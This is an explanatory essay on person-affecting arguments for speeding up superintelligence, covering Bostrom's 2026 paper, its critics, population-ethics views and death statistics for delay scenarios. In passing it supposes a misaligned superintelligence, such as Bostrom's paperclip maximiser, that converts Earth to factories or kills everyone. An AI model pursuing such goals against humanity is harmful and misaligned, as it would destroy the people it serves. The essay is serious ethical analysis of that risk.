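# Person-Affecting Arguments for Accelerating AI to Benefit People Alive Today

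## The argument for speed on behalf of people alive today

Person-affecting arguments for accelerating AI hold that advanced AI should come sooner because people alive now stand to gain from it, and many of them will be dead if it comes late. Disease, aging and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, a figure the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the fullest statement of the argument so far. An AI far more capable than any human scientist might find treatments for most of these causes of death, but it might also kill everyone. Careful versions of the argument account for both possibilities and address how much risk a person alive today should accept for the chance of a much longer and better life.

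Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that the chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify as a superintelligence because it was good at only one narrow thing, whereas a superintelligence would outdo the best human minds at practically everything, including scientific research. The hope of cures depends on that research. The danger comes from the machine's goals. Bostrom gave the example of a design mistake that leaves a superintelligence with the single aim of making paperclips, so that it starts turning the whole Earth into paperclip factories.

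Catastrophe risk is the probability that launching such a system kills everyone or, more generally, the expected share of people it kills. For someone who cares only about people now alive, a one-in-ten chance that all eight billion die has the same expected loss as the certain death of 800 million. The two differ greatly for someone who cares about humanity's whole future, because only the first could cause extinction.

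Behind that difference lies an old disagreement in moral philosophy. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for some particular person. An impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people whose existence depends on present choices. Imagine that people simply stopped having children, and that everyone now alive went on to a long and contented old age. On an impersonal view the missing generations are an enormous loss. On the plainest person-affecting view nobody has lost anything, and the end of humanity is bad only in so far as it spoils the lives of those who see it coming. (Person-affecting views differ among themselves over which people count, and over whether coming into existence can benefit anyone.)

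In numbered steps, the argument goes as follows.

1. People alive today are what matters in deciding when to build advanced AI, or they matter most.
2. Without advanced AI, nearly all of them will die within decades.
3. Well-designed superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths and make people's lives much better.
4. Delay therefore costs people alive today dearly: some die while they wait, and the rest go without the improvements for longer.
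5. The extra safety that delay buys is worth less to them than that cost.

So advanced AI should come sooner than it would if the world waited for more safety.

Premise 1 is a moral claim, and premises 2 and 3 are forecasts. Premise 4 more or less follows from the forecasts. Premise 5 compares two quantities, and someone can accept the first four premises and still reject the conclusion. The writer Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, shows how much the conclusion depends on the numbers. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point cut would prevent 800 million expected deaths, compared with about 62 million ordinary deaths in a year at Bostrom's daily rate. A one-point cut would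 prevent 80 million, compared with about 620 million ordinary deaths in ten years (Barnett says nearly a billion). These counts ignore how many more years each person would otherwise have lived.

### From *Astronomical Waste* to 2026

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) contains an early statement of the argument, though the paper is famous for a different conclusion. It estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The local supercluster of galaxies holds about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

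Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being whoever enjoys it, should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible well-being, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reasoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

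Bostrom then considered two cases for a utilitarian who has duties mainly to people who exist or will exist. In the first, nobody now living will survive to enjoy the resources of space. Extinction would then cut roughly 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a vast disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without overriding everything else.

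Suppose there is some chance, even one percent, that a breakthrough in life extension lets people alive today live to see that future. Their possible gain becomes enormous, but to receive it, humanity must survive and they must survive personally. The need for personal survival favors speed. Bostrom concluded that this kind of utilitarian must balance deaths from old age against deaths in a species-ending catastrophe. He outlined the first four premises but left the fifth open, giving no estimate of where the balance falls.

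In a footnote to the same paper, Bostrom explained why concern for persons in practice means concern for people who already exist. Any action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and so which people come to exist. The action therefore usually makes no particular future person better or worse off.

The other 2003 paper, on the ethics of advanced AI, also recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but mostly for another reason. Bostrom expected that superintelligence, if feasible, would be built sooner or later, and that advanced nanotechnology posed a grave danger of its own. He argued that superintelligence could help contain nanotechnology if it came first, whereas humanity would otherwise have to survive both. This argument would appeal just as much to someone who cared only about future generations, so it doesn't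 particularly support the person-affecting case.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on how machine intelligence might overtake humans and how to keep it safe, repeated the contrast in passing. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book's fourteenth chapter, says that the person-affecting perspective favors speed because people alive today are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology may save them. It adds that once a society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life with a particular technology, people who hold this view should become afraid of catastrophe again, since they now have far more to lose.

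Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, applied the idea to advice on governance. They split the goal of technological progress in two: that civilization eventually reaches its potential, and that it does so soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of the benefits. They wrote that the weight of each part depends on one's values. For people who care a great deal about their own or their family's survival, the appeal of a given path may depend on whether it is fast enough to save them. But a self-interested person who heavily discounts distant years of life might prefer to postpone superintelligence until death is close, because its arrival brings a spike of risk.

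These arguments stayed within a small literature until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Fortune (2023) quoted its claims that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths a suppressed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted its claim that medicine is in the stone age compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together. The murder claim is an extreme version of premise 4, and it leaves out the deaths that faster AI might cause, which premise 5 needs for its comparison. A more measured version appears in *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, which grants that rapid AI-driven cures are "a big assumption" but calculates that if they came twelve months earlier, over 60 million more people would be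 alive to benefit.

Barnett's essays supply much of what the manifesto left out, above all a reply to people who would wait for the sake of future generations. An earlier post by Barnett had called benefits such as curing aging commensurate with the downside of existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential). The 2026 essay adds two arguments. The first is that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, so the decision should rest on the benefits to people alive today, which are at least roughly foreseeable. The second is that an asteroid might leave a dead planet, whereas AIs that wiped out humanity would presumably survive and might build a civilization of their own. Barnett concludes that the loss would fall on the eight billion people now living, and that both the risks and the benefits of AI should be weighed by their effects on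 those people.

The second argument works only if a civilization of machines would be worth about as much as a human one. A reader who doubts that the machines would be conscious, or that they would value anything humans value, has little reason to accept it. The first argument is harder to dismiss, but it is difficult to apply to extinction, because at least one long-run consequence of everybody dying is easy to forecast. Barnett also relies on a low estimate of the danger, and conceded in an online exchange, under the name MatthewJBar, that the case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low".

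### What Bostrom's 2026 paper claims and leaves out

Bostrom's working paper drops that dependence, which is why it drew so much attention. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on developing advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since most people who have ever lived are already dead and the rest will die within decades. On the paper's simplest assumptions, launching immediately gives people alive today a higher life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance that the AI kills everyone is below 97 percent. Bostrom then uses more elaborate models to examine when to launch, given that safety research lowers the risk over time.

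The two sides picture the gamble differently. Some writers, among them the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, have likened building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player who pulls the trigger takes a 17 percent chance of death for some prize, when he could put the gun down and walk away unharmed. The analogy implies that humanity is safe until somebody builds superintelligence.

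Bostrom instead uses the analogy of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it works, gives the patient many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's appetite for risk, how much they value the later years, and how much better life would be after a cure. It also depends on whether a more skillful surgeon may become available, though the disease continues while the patient waits. Both analogies involve a real chance of sudden death, but they differ over what happens to someone who declines.

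The paper covers less ground than its more quotable lines suggest. Bostrom leaves the impersonal perspective entirely for future work. The models also exclude what he calls "arcane" considerations: whether the world is a computer simulation, whether digital minds have moral status, what aliens or rival superintelligences might do, and how to handle infinite quantities in ethics. Bostrom regards these as relevant and important but says that including them at the start would obscure simpler points. The paper does not precisely define AGI or superintelligence, and it treats the launch as a single event, although Bostrom expects it may be gradual.

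The paper also stops short of recommending a policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire, for instance by pushing the work into secret or military programs. The closest thing to advice is the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach AGI quickly, then be ready to slow down before deploying it in full. The paper presents the person-affecting stance as one of several perspectives, not as a complete ethical view. In discussion with readers, Bostrom has said that it may be one component of a more plausible view and declined to argue that it is the correct one.

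Olle Häggström, whose 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* had already worried about policymakers taking Bostrom's calculations literally, does not think these disclaimers are enough. In *Full speed ahead!* Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom spread reckless conclusions while disowning them. The charge has some force. Bostrom's subtitle and opening pages state the restriction plainly, but the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding "on this view", and readers are most likely to repeat that sentence. This weak hedging does not show that the argument itself is wrong.

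### Which premises the critics attack

Häggström mainly disputes premise 1. He cares about future generations, suspects that most people's preferences extend well beyond their own well-being, and objects that Bostrom's models omit such concerns. Philosophers who give future people even modest weight also dispute this premise, because a small weight multiplied by a very large number of people may outweigh the interests of everyone now living.

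Medical advances could weaken the claim that nearly everyone alive will die without advanced AI (premise 2). If researchers could slow aging with less dangerous tools, or preserve the brains of the dying well enough for later revival, people alive today could wait longer for superintelligence.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that smarter-than-human AI could speed up cures for cancer, heart disease and the diseases of aging. Delay would therefore mean more deaths, they say, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". They doubt that anyone building superintelligence soon could make it "well-designed", as premise 3 requires. They also call the choice between gambling now and never having the benefits a false dichotomy, because the world could take the time to do the job properly. This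 bears on premise 5, because if waiting turns a near-certain disaster into a probable success, people alive today should want to wait, or at least those young enough to see the end of the wait should. Doubts about whether the cures would reach poor people as well as rich ones also count against premise 3.

Disputes over premise 4 are about how much people alive today would lose from a delay. Critics can question how many people would die during a delay of a given length, whether a year of life centuries from now is worth as much as next year, and whether each additional year is worth as much after the first seventy or eighty. Premise 5 depends on all of these questions and on others, chiefly how dangerous a launch would be today and how fast safety research is reducing the danger. A critic who thinks the present risk is very high and expects steady progress on safety can accept Bostrom's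 moral starting point, use the same models, and still favor a long delay.

Two further objections grant the premises but deny that the conclusion follows. The first is that people may not want what a calculation of their interests recommends. The second is that most of the world has had no say in accelerating AI, whereas a heart patient consents to an operation.

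## Which people count: presentist, necessitarian, narrow and wide views

The first premise of the argument for speed is that only people alive today matter, or that they matter most. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective. In population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people, "person-affecting" covers a family of views, and the one that counts only people alive now is called presentism. In *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, Greaves found few if any serious defenders of presentism. The other views also count some people who do not exist yet, and not all of these views favor speed.

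### Presentism and a ten-year delay

Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 5 percent risk of killing everyone, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Suppose also that a successful launch prevents nearly all deaths from other causes. After ten years the risk is 5 × 0.9^10, or about 1.7 percent. By then, at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.62 billion of today's 8.2 billion people have died of other causes.

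| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the launch kills everyone | 5% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary deaths before the launch | none | 0.62 billion |
| People from today still alive at the launch | 8.2 billion | 7.58 billion |
| Expected deaths from the launch | 0.41 billion | 0.13 billion |
| Total expected deaths among people alive today | 0.41 billion | 0.75 billion |

Launching now means fewer expected deaths among people alive today, so presentism favors speed. In Bostrom's fuller model, which counts years of life instead of deaths and lets the launch date vary, launching as soon as possible is also best for this starting risk and rate of progress.

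The death figure is rough but plausible. It implies that about 0.76 percent of the world's people die each year. According to United Nations data that Bostrom cites, life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30. A population of constant size with that life expectancy would lose one person in 73 each year, or 1.4 percent, but a young, growing population like the world's should lose a good deal less.

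Two other simplifications in the table matter more. Even a successful launch would not stop every accident. At the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which Bostrom assumes, about 0.05 billion people would still die in the ten years after an early launch, which narrows the gap but does not close it. The table also counts every death equally, which is fair only if a cure for aging would give an 85-year-old about as many extra years as a child. If it gave old people only a few, the comparison could reverse, because a catastrophe would kill the young as well as the old.

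Presentism can favor waiting if the danger is high enough. Under the same assumptions about ordinary deaths and the rate of safety progress, a ten-year wait saves more people alive today than an immediate launch once the starting risk exceeds about 11 percent.

Presentism is appealing because living people already have something at stake, whereas nobody can yet identify the people of 2150. In Greaves's survey, the difficult case for presentism to handle is a choice between two equally large futures, one of blissful lives and one of hellish lives, neither of which includes anyone now alive. Presentism ranks them as equally good. By the same reasoning, an AI launch that gave everyone alive today a thousand happy years but left all later generations in torment would count as a complete success.

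### How the pace of AI changes who will exist

An obvious repair, counting anyone whom a choice harms, whenever they live, runs into the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split second's delay in conception would probably mean a different sperm, and so a different child. Parfit asked how many people could truthfully claim that they would have existed even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, likewise argues that a carbon policy would change when and how people conceive, so the trillions who lived two centuries later would be different individuals from those who would have lived without it.

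Superintelligence would disrupt daily life far more than a carbon policy would. It would change where people work, whom they meet, how long they stay fertile and which evenings they spend at home. These changes would affect which children are conceived soon after the launch, and the effect would spread as those children grew up and had children of their own. If the launch moved by ten years, most of the people born several decades from now would be different people.

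Suppose a hasty launch leaves the people of 2200 with lives that are worth living but much worse than the lives a careful launch would have led to. None of them can complain, because after a careful launch different people would have existed and had those better lives. If one outcome can be worse than another only by being worse for someone, the hasty launch did not wrong them. Parfit's example was a community that uses up its natural resources, making life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. Most philosophers think such a community acts wrongly.

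A few philosophers accept the conclusion. David Boonin argues that the sense of wrongdoing comes from confusion. In ordinary life, when someone is badly off, somebody has often made them worse off, and people carry this assumption over to unusual cases where it does not hold. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who clearly distinguish being badly off from being made worse off still judge the depletion wrong.

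### Necessitarianism and actualism

Necessitarianism counts the people who will exist whichever option the decision-maker picks, on the grounds that a choice can help or hurt only them. If somebody buries broken glass in a wood, a neighbor's child may step on it in ten years. The child has not yet been conceived, but the neighbors will have the same child whether or not the glass is buried. Necessitarianism clearly improves on presentism by counting this child, whom presentism ignores.

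In the launch example, however, the two views count almost the same people. Those who will exist whether the launch comes now or in ten years are the 8.2 billion alive today, the babies already on the way, and perhaps a few more conceived before the launch date starts to affect who is conceived. Even a distant descendant whose conception was unaffected by the date would not be a necessary person, because a launch that killed everyone now would prevent that person from existing. So the expected deaths barely change, and necessitarianism favors launching now.

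The problem with necessitarianism is that who counts depends on which options are available. Greaves shows this with a three-option case, illustrated here with a parent's choice. The parent can give a child a wonderful life by making a small sacrifice, or a poor life with no sacrifice. The child exists either way and so counts, which makes the wonderful life the better option. If the parent can also choose to have no child, the child no longer exists in every option and so doesn't count. The poor life then ranks above the wonderful one because it is slightly better for the parent.

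Actualism counts everyone who ever lives, past, present or future, and nobody who merely might have lived. This fits the common feeling that a child who will exist deserves as much concern as one alive now, and that a child who never exists deserves none. But which people ever live depends on the choice being evaluated.

Counting only the welfare of actual people gives no stable answer to someone who has yet to choose, because who is actual depends on the choice and its outcome. If humanity launches now and survives, the actual people include all the generations that follow, hardly any of whom would have lived after a ten-year delay, so the early launch looks far better than waiting. If humanity waits and survives, a different set of generations is actual, and waiting looks far better. If the early launch kills everyone, the actual people are only its victims and those who died before them,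 and the early launch looks dreadful.

Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, makes a related point about a strong form of actualism, which in some cases requires people to create someone if they do in fact create her and not to create her if they don't. This gives them little guidance before they choose. An actualist could stop the verdict from depending on the choice by denying that later people gain anything from existing. Then only people who live in both histories can affect the verdict, so it matches the necessitarian one.

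### Whether existence can benefit a person

Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, states the person-affecting restriction precisely: if one outcome is better than another, it is better for at least one individual, and if it is better for someone and worse for no one, then it is better. This is largely uncontroversial when both outcomes contain the same people. But suppose Peter lives happily in outcome A and never exists in outcome B. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) point out, the restriction has radically different implications depending on whether A is better for Peter.

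On narrow views, never existing cannot be worse for a person than existing. John Broome's standard argument is that if Peter had never lived, there would have been no Peter for things to be worse for. Narrow views also fit Jan Narveson's much-quoted slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". In the launch example, a narrow view gives no weight to the happy people who would never exist after an extinction. That leaves the interests of people alive today, which favor speed.

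Arrhenius describes a hard case for the strictly narrow view. A country can adopt an energy policy that makes its present people slightly better off but produces waste that will make later people miserable. Without the policy, different people would live later, and they would live very well. The strictly narrow view ranks the policy as the better option because present people gain from it and nobody who exists in both outcomes loses. A badly handled launch of superintelligence could similarly benefit present people while making later people miserable.

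On wide views, causing someone to exist can benefit that person. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, held that it does so if their life is worth living, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. This wording avoids Broome's argument, and the view reverses the result in the launch example. Delay causes a net 0.34 billion expected deaths among people alive today, but it cuts the risk of extinction by about 3.3 percentage points. If a future life counts as much as a present one, delay is better if more than about 10.5 billion people would live after a successful launch. Thornley describes a possible future with 10^17 people, in which ten billion people a century live on Earth for a billion years.

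So a person can hold a person-affecting view in good standing and favor delay. The price is that little remains to set the view apart from its rivals. Arrhenius points out that total utilitarianism satisfies the restriction perfectly well once existence counts as a benefit. A wide view that simply adds up benefits then inherits the best-known problem of total utilitarianism, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Parfit hoped to resist this by also giving weight to how much each person benefits. (Mixed views, which count future people for something but for less than the living, fall between wide and narrow ones.)

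Thornley uses "wide" for a different, weaker idea, as does Thomas (2019) in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. On this idea, which could be called a matching view, nobody has to create happy people. But if both outcomes contain future people, we compare those in one with those in the other, even though they are different individuals, and it is better that the future people be better off. Thornley gives the example of choosing between creating a healthy child with welfare 100 and a different, unhealthy child with welfare 1. A narrow view permits either choice, while a matching view requires creating the healthy child, which deals with the non-identity problem without imposing a duty to procreate.

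In a talk on the same work, Thomas sketched how such a view could handle risk. The view first adds up the effects on people who exist either way. It then compares equal expected numbers of other people from the two options and ignores any surplus, unless the surplus people's lives would be bad. Suppose F future people would exist if humanity survived the launch. Launching now gives 0.95F expected future people, and launching in ten years gives about 0.983F. The view compares 0.95F people from each option and ignores the surplus from waiting.

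If later lives would be equally good whether the launch is early or late, they cancel out in the comparison, and the interests of people alive today favor speed. If waiting would make later lives even slightly better, the gain could far outweigh everything else. With 10^17 people to follow, improving the average life by one part in a million is worth about 95 billion lives. An early launch that made later lives slightly better would be favored just as strongly. On a matching view, then, the decision may depend almost entirely on which launch leads to better lives in the far future, which the death counts in the table don't measure.

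### The asymmetry

Many people who like Narveson's slogan make an exception for miserable lives. Thomas states this asymmetry for a choice between creating nobody and creating some additional people, with no effect on anyone else. One ought not to create the additional people if they would certainly have bad lives, while creating them is permissible but not required if they would certainly have good lives. The usual reason given is that someone created with a wretched life has a complaint, whereas if a happy person is never created, nobody exists to complain.

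It is hard to find a principle that supports both halves. Broome argues that existing cannot be better for a happy person than never existing, because if that person had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Arrhenius observes that the same reasoning implies that existing cannot be worse for a miserable person.

In the launch example, the asymmetry favors speed mainly because speed is more likely to end the human race, which may alarm the asymmetry's supporters. The interests of people alive today still favor speed. Future happy lives count for nothing, but future miserable lives count against whichever option produces more of them. Waiting makes human survival more likely, so it produces more people and, other things equal, more miserable people. If one in a thousand of 10^17 later people had a bad life, the delay would add about three trillion miserable lives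 in expectation, and the happy lives would not offset them.

Nils Holtug raised a general version of this objection. He argued that if a few people in every generation are bound to be miserable, and the happiness of the rest counts for nothing, humanity ought to stop having children. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that this argument works only if a mixture of bad and neutral additions is always bad overall, which anyone who accepts the asymmetry already has reason to deny.

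Mogensen's case starts with one person, Afryea, at a welfare of 5. A second population adds Beom-seok and Csaba, whose lives are worth living, each at 1. By the asymmetry, this population is not worse than Afryea alone. A third population has the same three people, but with Beom-seok at −1 and Csaba at 5. Csaba's gain is larger than Beom-seok's loss, so the third population is plausibly better than the second. It follows that Afryea alone is not better than the third population, which adds one bad life and one good life. Good lives can therefore offset bad ones, even though they add nothing by themselves. Broome regards this as a defect and calls such neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up bad things and neutralizes them.

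Neutrality can also cancel out good things. In Mogensen's variation, Afryea starts alone at a welfare level of 5, then rises to 6 as Beom-seok comes into existence at 1. It would be better for both to be at 5, but by neutrality that is no better than Afryea alone at 5. So the original change was not an improvement, although it helped Afryea and hurt nobody. Mogensen applies this argument to the value of human survival, but it also threatens the case for accelerating AI. Each launch date brings its own later generations into existence. If adding people can cancel out a gain to someone already alive, it might also cancel out the benefit of the lives that an early launch saves, leaving neither date better.

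The asymmetry can even favor delay. Thomas notes that a great many views support efforts to make bad future lives fewer and less severe. On the strict reading, where happy lives offset nothing, waiting would produce fewer miserable people overall if it lowered the share of bad lives by more than about 3 percent, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 0.96 in 1,000. Nobody knows whether ten more years of preparation would do that, but the required reduction is small.

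Person-affecting views also differ over whether creating good lives can justify making existing people worse off. Thornley, borrowing terms from Thomas, calls a view hard if it forbids this tradeoff, and soft if it permits it when the new lives are good enough. Delay would lead to a net 0.34 billion expected deaths among people alive today, but would raise the chance that later generations exist. If that is the only benefit of delay, a hard view requires launching now, while a soft view allows either choice. Thomas finds the soft verdict fairly plausible, arguing that a reason can be strong enough to justify an act without being the kind that requires it. An advocate of speed who holds a soft view can therefore say that a fast launch is permissible, but not that waiting is wrong.

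### Objections to narrow views, and replies

On a narrow view, a launch that kills eight billion people is wrong, but the absence of everyone who might have come after them does not make it worse. Thomas points out that the asymmetry permits choosing a future with no people over one with 10^20 flourishing people when those are the only two options.

Some defenders answer that welfare is not the only thing at stake. Mogensen cites G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick for the idea that humanity is worth conserving as an existing thing of value, much like a species or a great work of art. Extinction can then be terrible even if no one has a duty to create happy people. The reply is reasonable, but it makes narrow views less useful to the advocate of speed. If extinction is bad for reasons beyond the deaths it involves, cutting the risk from 5 percent to 1.7 percent is worth more than the table shows,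 and someone has to weigh that against a third of a billion lives.

Narrow views can also go round in circles. Thomas gives a case in which Adam stands for the current generation, and Eve and Cain for possible future people:

- Option 1: Adam has a welfare of 100, and Eve and Cain do not exist.
- Option 2: all three have 105.
- Option 3: Adam has 95, and Eve and Cain have 125 each.

Option 2 beats option 1, since it benefits Adam and creates two people with good lives. Option 3 beats option 2, since the same people exist and are better off on average. Yet a hard view prefers option 1 to option 3, because Adam is better off in option 1 and nobody has to create Eve and Cain. Arrhenius argues from a similar cycle that a strictly narrow view contradicts itself if it is read as ranking outcomes from better to worse.

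Thomas agrees that "better than" cannot run in a circle, so he states his theory in terms of which of two options one ought to choose. These pairwise choices can still form a cycle, as they can in elections, where a majority can prefer one candidate to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Voting theorists have devised ways to pick a winner anyway, and Thomas adapts one of them. Cycles matter here because AI could be launched in any of many years, and choosing now over ten years from now on a narrow view does not settle which date is best. Presentism avoids the problem and makes the arithmetic simplest because it adds up welfare over a fixed list of people, but hardly any philosopher defends it.

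A similar problem arises when irrelevant options affect a theory's verdict. Melinda Roberts and Christopher Meacham, among others, have explored views on which we should minimize harm, where a person's harm is the amount by which their life falls short of the best they could have had, and people who never exist suffer none. In the two-way launch example, such a view favors speed, because later people who exist under only one option could not have done better under the other. But Thomas discusses a case of Jacob Ross's in which this rule goes wrong. In option 1, Adam has 10 and Eve never exists. In option 2, both have 20. In option 3, Adam has −200 and Eve has 100. Option 2 looks clearly best, and it minimizes harm in a two-way choice against either of the others. When all three are available, however, option 1 minimizes harm. It harms Adam by 10, whereas option 2 harms Eve by 80 because she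 could have had 100.

Greaves reports that some defenders see this kind of dependence as a virtue. They can say that whether a person has a fair complaint depends on what else could have been done for them. This argument is persuasive when the missing option was a serious one, but less so here, since no sensible person would choose option 3. Thomas instead requires that an option which wins every two-way comparison should win overall.

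Risk makes the problem harder, and the launch decision is mostly about risk. In one example, a couple could have a child whose welfare depends on a coin toss. The child will have a splendid life (welfare 100) if the coin lands heads or tails, and a slightly bad one (−1) if it lands on its edge. A rule that minimizes expected harm forbids having the child, because it counts the tiny chance of a bad life but gives no weight to the near-certainty of a splendid one. Any child might turn out miserable, so the rule would forbid having children at all.

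Thomas prefers the view that creating people is permissible if their lives would be good in expectation, and offers principles for extending a theory of riskless choices to risky ones. The results can depart from standard expected utility theory, which assumes that preferences do not cycle.

Another response, defended in different versions by David Heyd and Ralf Bader, is that outcomes with different populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In Bader's version, the populations must differ in size. Launching now and launching in ten years would almost certainly lead to populations that differ in both membership and size, so neither version ranks the two outcomes. Greaves objects that these views also provide no ranking when adding a single person would turn everyone else's life from bliss into hell.

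## Deaths from aging and disease during a delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, is now slightly low. The United Nations projected in 2024 that 63.6 million people would die in 2026, or about 174,000 a day (Statistics Times, *World death and birth rate*, 2025).

In 2015–19 civil registries recorded about 60 percent of the world's deaths, and under 7 percent of those in sub-Saharan Africa, so demographers estimate the rest from surveys, censuses and models. The UN estimates that 61.7 million people died in 2023. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a long-running academic effort to count deaths and illness by cause, estimates 60.0 million, with a range of 59.0 to 61.2 million (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*). Despite the incomplete records, the two totals differ by only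 about 3 percent, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about what AI could do for medicine.

### Who dies, and of what

Most people who die are old. The average age at death was 63.4 in 2023, up from 46.8 in 1990, and more people die between 80 and 84 than in any other five-year age group. Children under five account for 4.7 million deaths, about 8 percent of the total, and children aged 5 to 14 for another 0.9 million. The average age at death is 80.9 for women in rich countries and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa, partly because Africa's population is much younger.

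Noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia caused 74 percent of deaths in 2023, up from 58 percent in 2000, according to the World Health Organization's *Public health round-up* (2026). Diseases of the heart and blood vessels alone killed 19.2 million people, about one in three deaths, according to Scimex's *Heart-related diseases caused 1-in-3 deaths globally in 2023*. Infections, complications of pregnancy and birth, and poor nutrition killed 10.3 million, or 17 percent, according to the Global Burden of Disease study. Injuries caused most of the remaining deaths.

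Counting years of life instead of deaths gives more weight to deaths at young ages. For each death, the GBD collaborators count the years a person of that age could expect to live at the lowest death rates found in any country. On this measure the world lost 1.81 billion years of life in 2023, about 30 years per death. Deaths from infection, childbirth or poor nutrition took away 54 years on average, because so many of the victims were babies, compared with about 25 for other deaths. Infection, childbirth and poor nutrition therefore caused 17 percent of deaths but 31 percent of the lost years.

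### How much of this is aging

Death statistics list causes such as heart attacks and strokes, not aging, so estimating aging's share of deaths requires first defining which diseases count as aging-related. *What Is an Aging-Related Disease?* (Le Couteur and Thillainadesan, 2022) notes that no standard definition exists and proposes counting a disease as aging-related if new cases rise exponentially with age and keep rising to the end of life.

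Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, take a similar approach but look at harm instead of new cases. They used an algorithm to sort 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they cause the greatest loss of healthy life. The algorithm produced four groups. Harm peaks in infancy in the first, early adulthood in the second and later adulthood in the third. In the fourth, which they call aging-related, harm keeps rising with age. This group includes heart disease, type 2 diabetes, chronic lung and kidney disease, dementia and some cancers, and it makes up just over two-fifths of the world's burden of death and disability.

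This definition excludes even some diseases that few 20-year-olds get, such as ovarian cancer and motor neuron disease, because their burden peaks late in life and then declines. Kevin Kuruc and David Manley use a much broader definition in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*. They attribute most of the world's deaths to senescence, the body's deterioration with age. They point out that age also raises the risk of dying from a lung infection or an accident; an 85-year-old who dies of pneumonia, for example, would probably have survived it at 25.

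Under the broad definition, aging causes roughly 80 percent of deaths. This estimate assumes that without aging, adults would die at the rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, which Bostrom puts at about 0.07 percent a year. Of some 60 million deaths a year, 5.5 million are of children under 15, and the whole world population would suffer another 5.7 million at the young adult rate. That leaves about 49 million deaths from aging. This method overcounts, because it includes deaths such as that of a 35-year-old in a poor country from tuberculosis or a car crash. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's widely repeated estimate is lower, at about two-thirds of deaths. Somewhere between two-thirds and four-fifths seems reasonable.

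The argument for speed depends on the share of deaths that AI could eventually prevent, whether or not aging causes them. That could include deaths from malaria and car crashes as well as strokes. If everyone had the death rate Bostrom uses for young adults, yearly deaths would fall from 62 million to under 6 million, a drop of about 91 percent.

### Deaths during a delay and deaths caused by it

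If the world launches superintelligence a year later than it could have, about 62 million people die in the meantime. Most of them would have died even without the delay, because a superintelligence would need time to find treatments, test them and get them to patients. For example, it would not save someone who had a fatal stroke the week after the launch.

A delay causes a death only if the person would have lived had the launch been on time. Suppose that 62 million people a year would die without AI treatments, and that the treatments prevent 10 percent of these deaths in the first year after launch, 25 percent in the second, 45 percent in the third, and 60 percent in each year after that. The table compares a launch on time with a launch one year late.

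| Year | Deaths prevented, launch on time | Deaths prevented, launch a year late | Extra deaths from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 6.2 million |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 9.3 million |
| 3 | 45% | 25% | 12.4 million |
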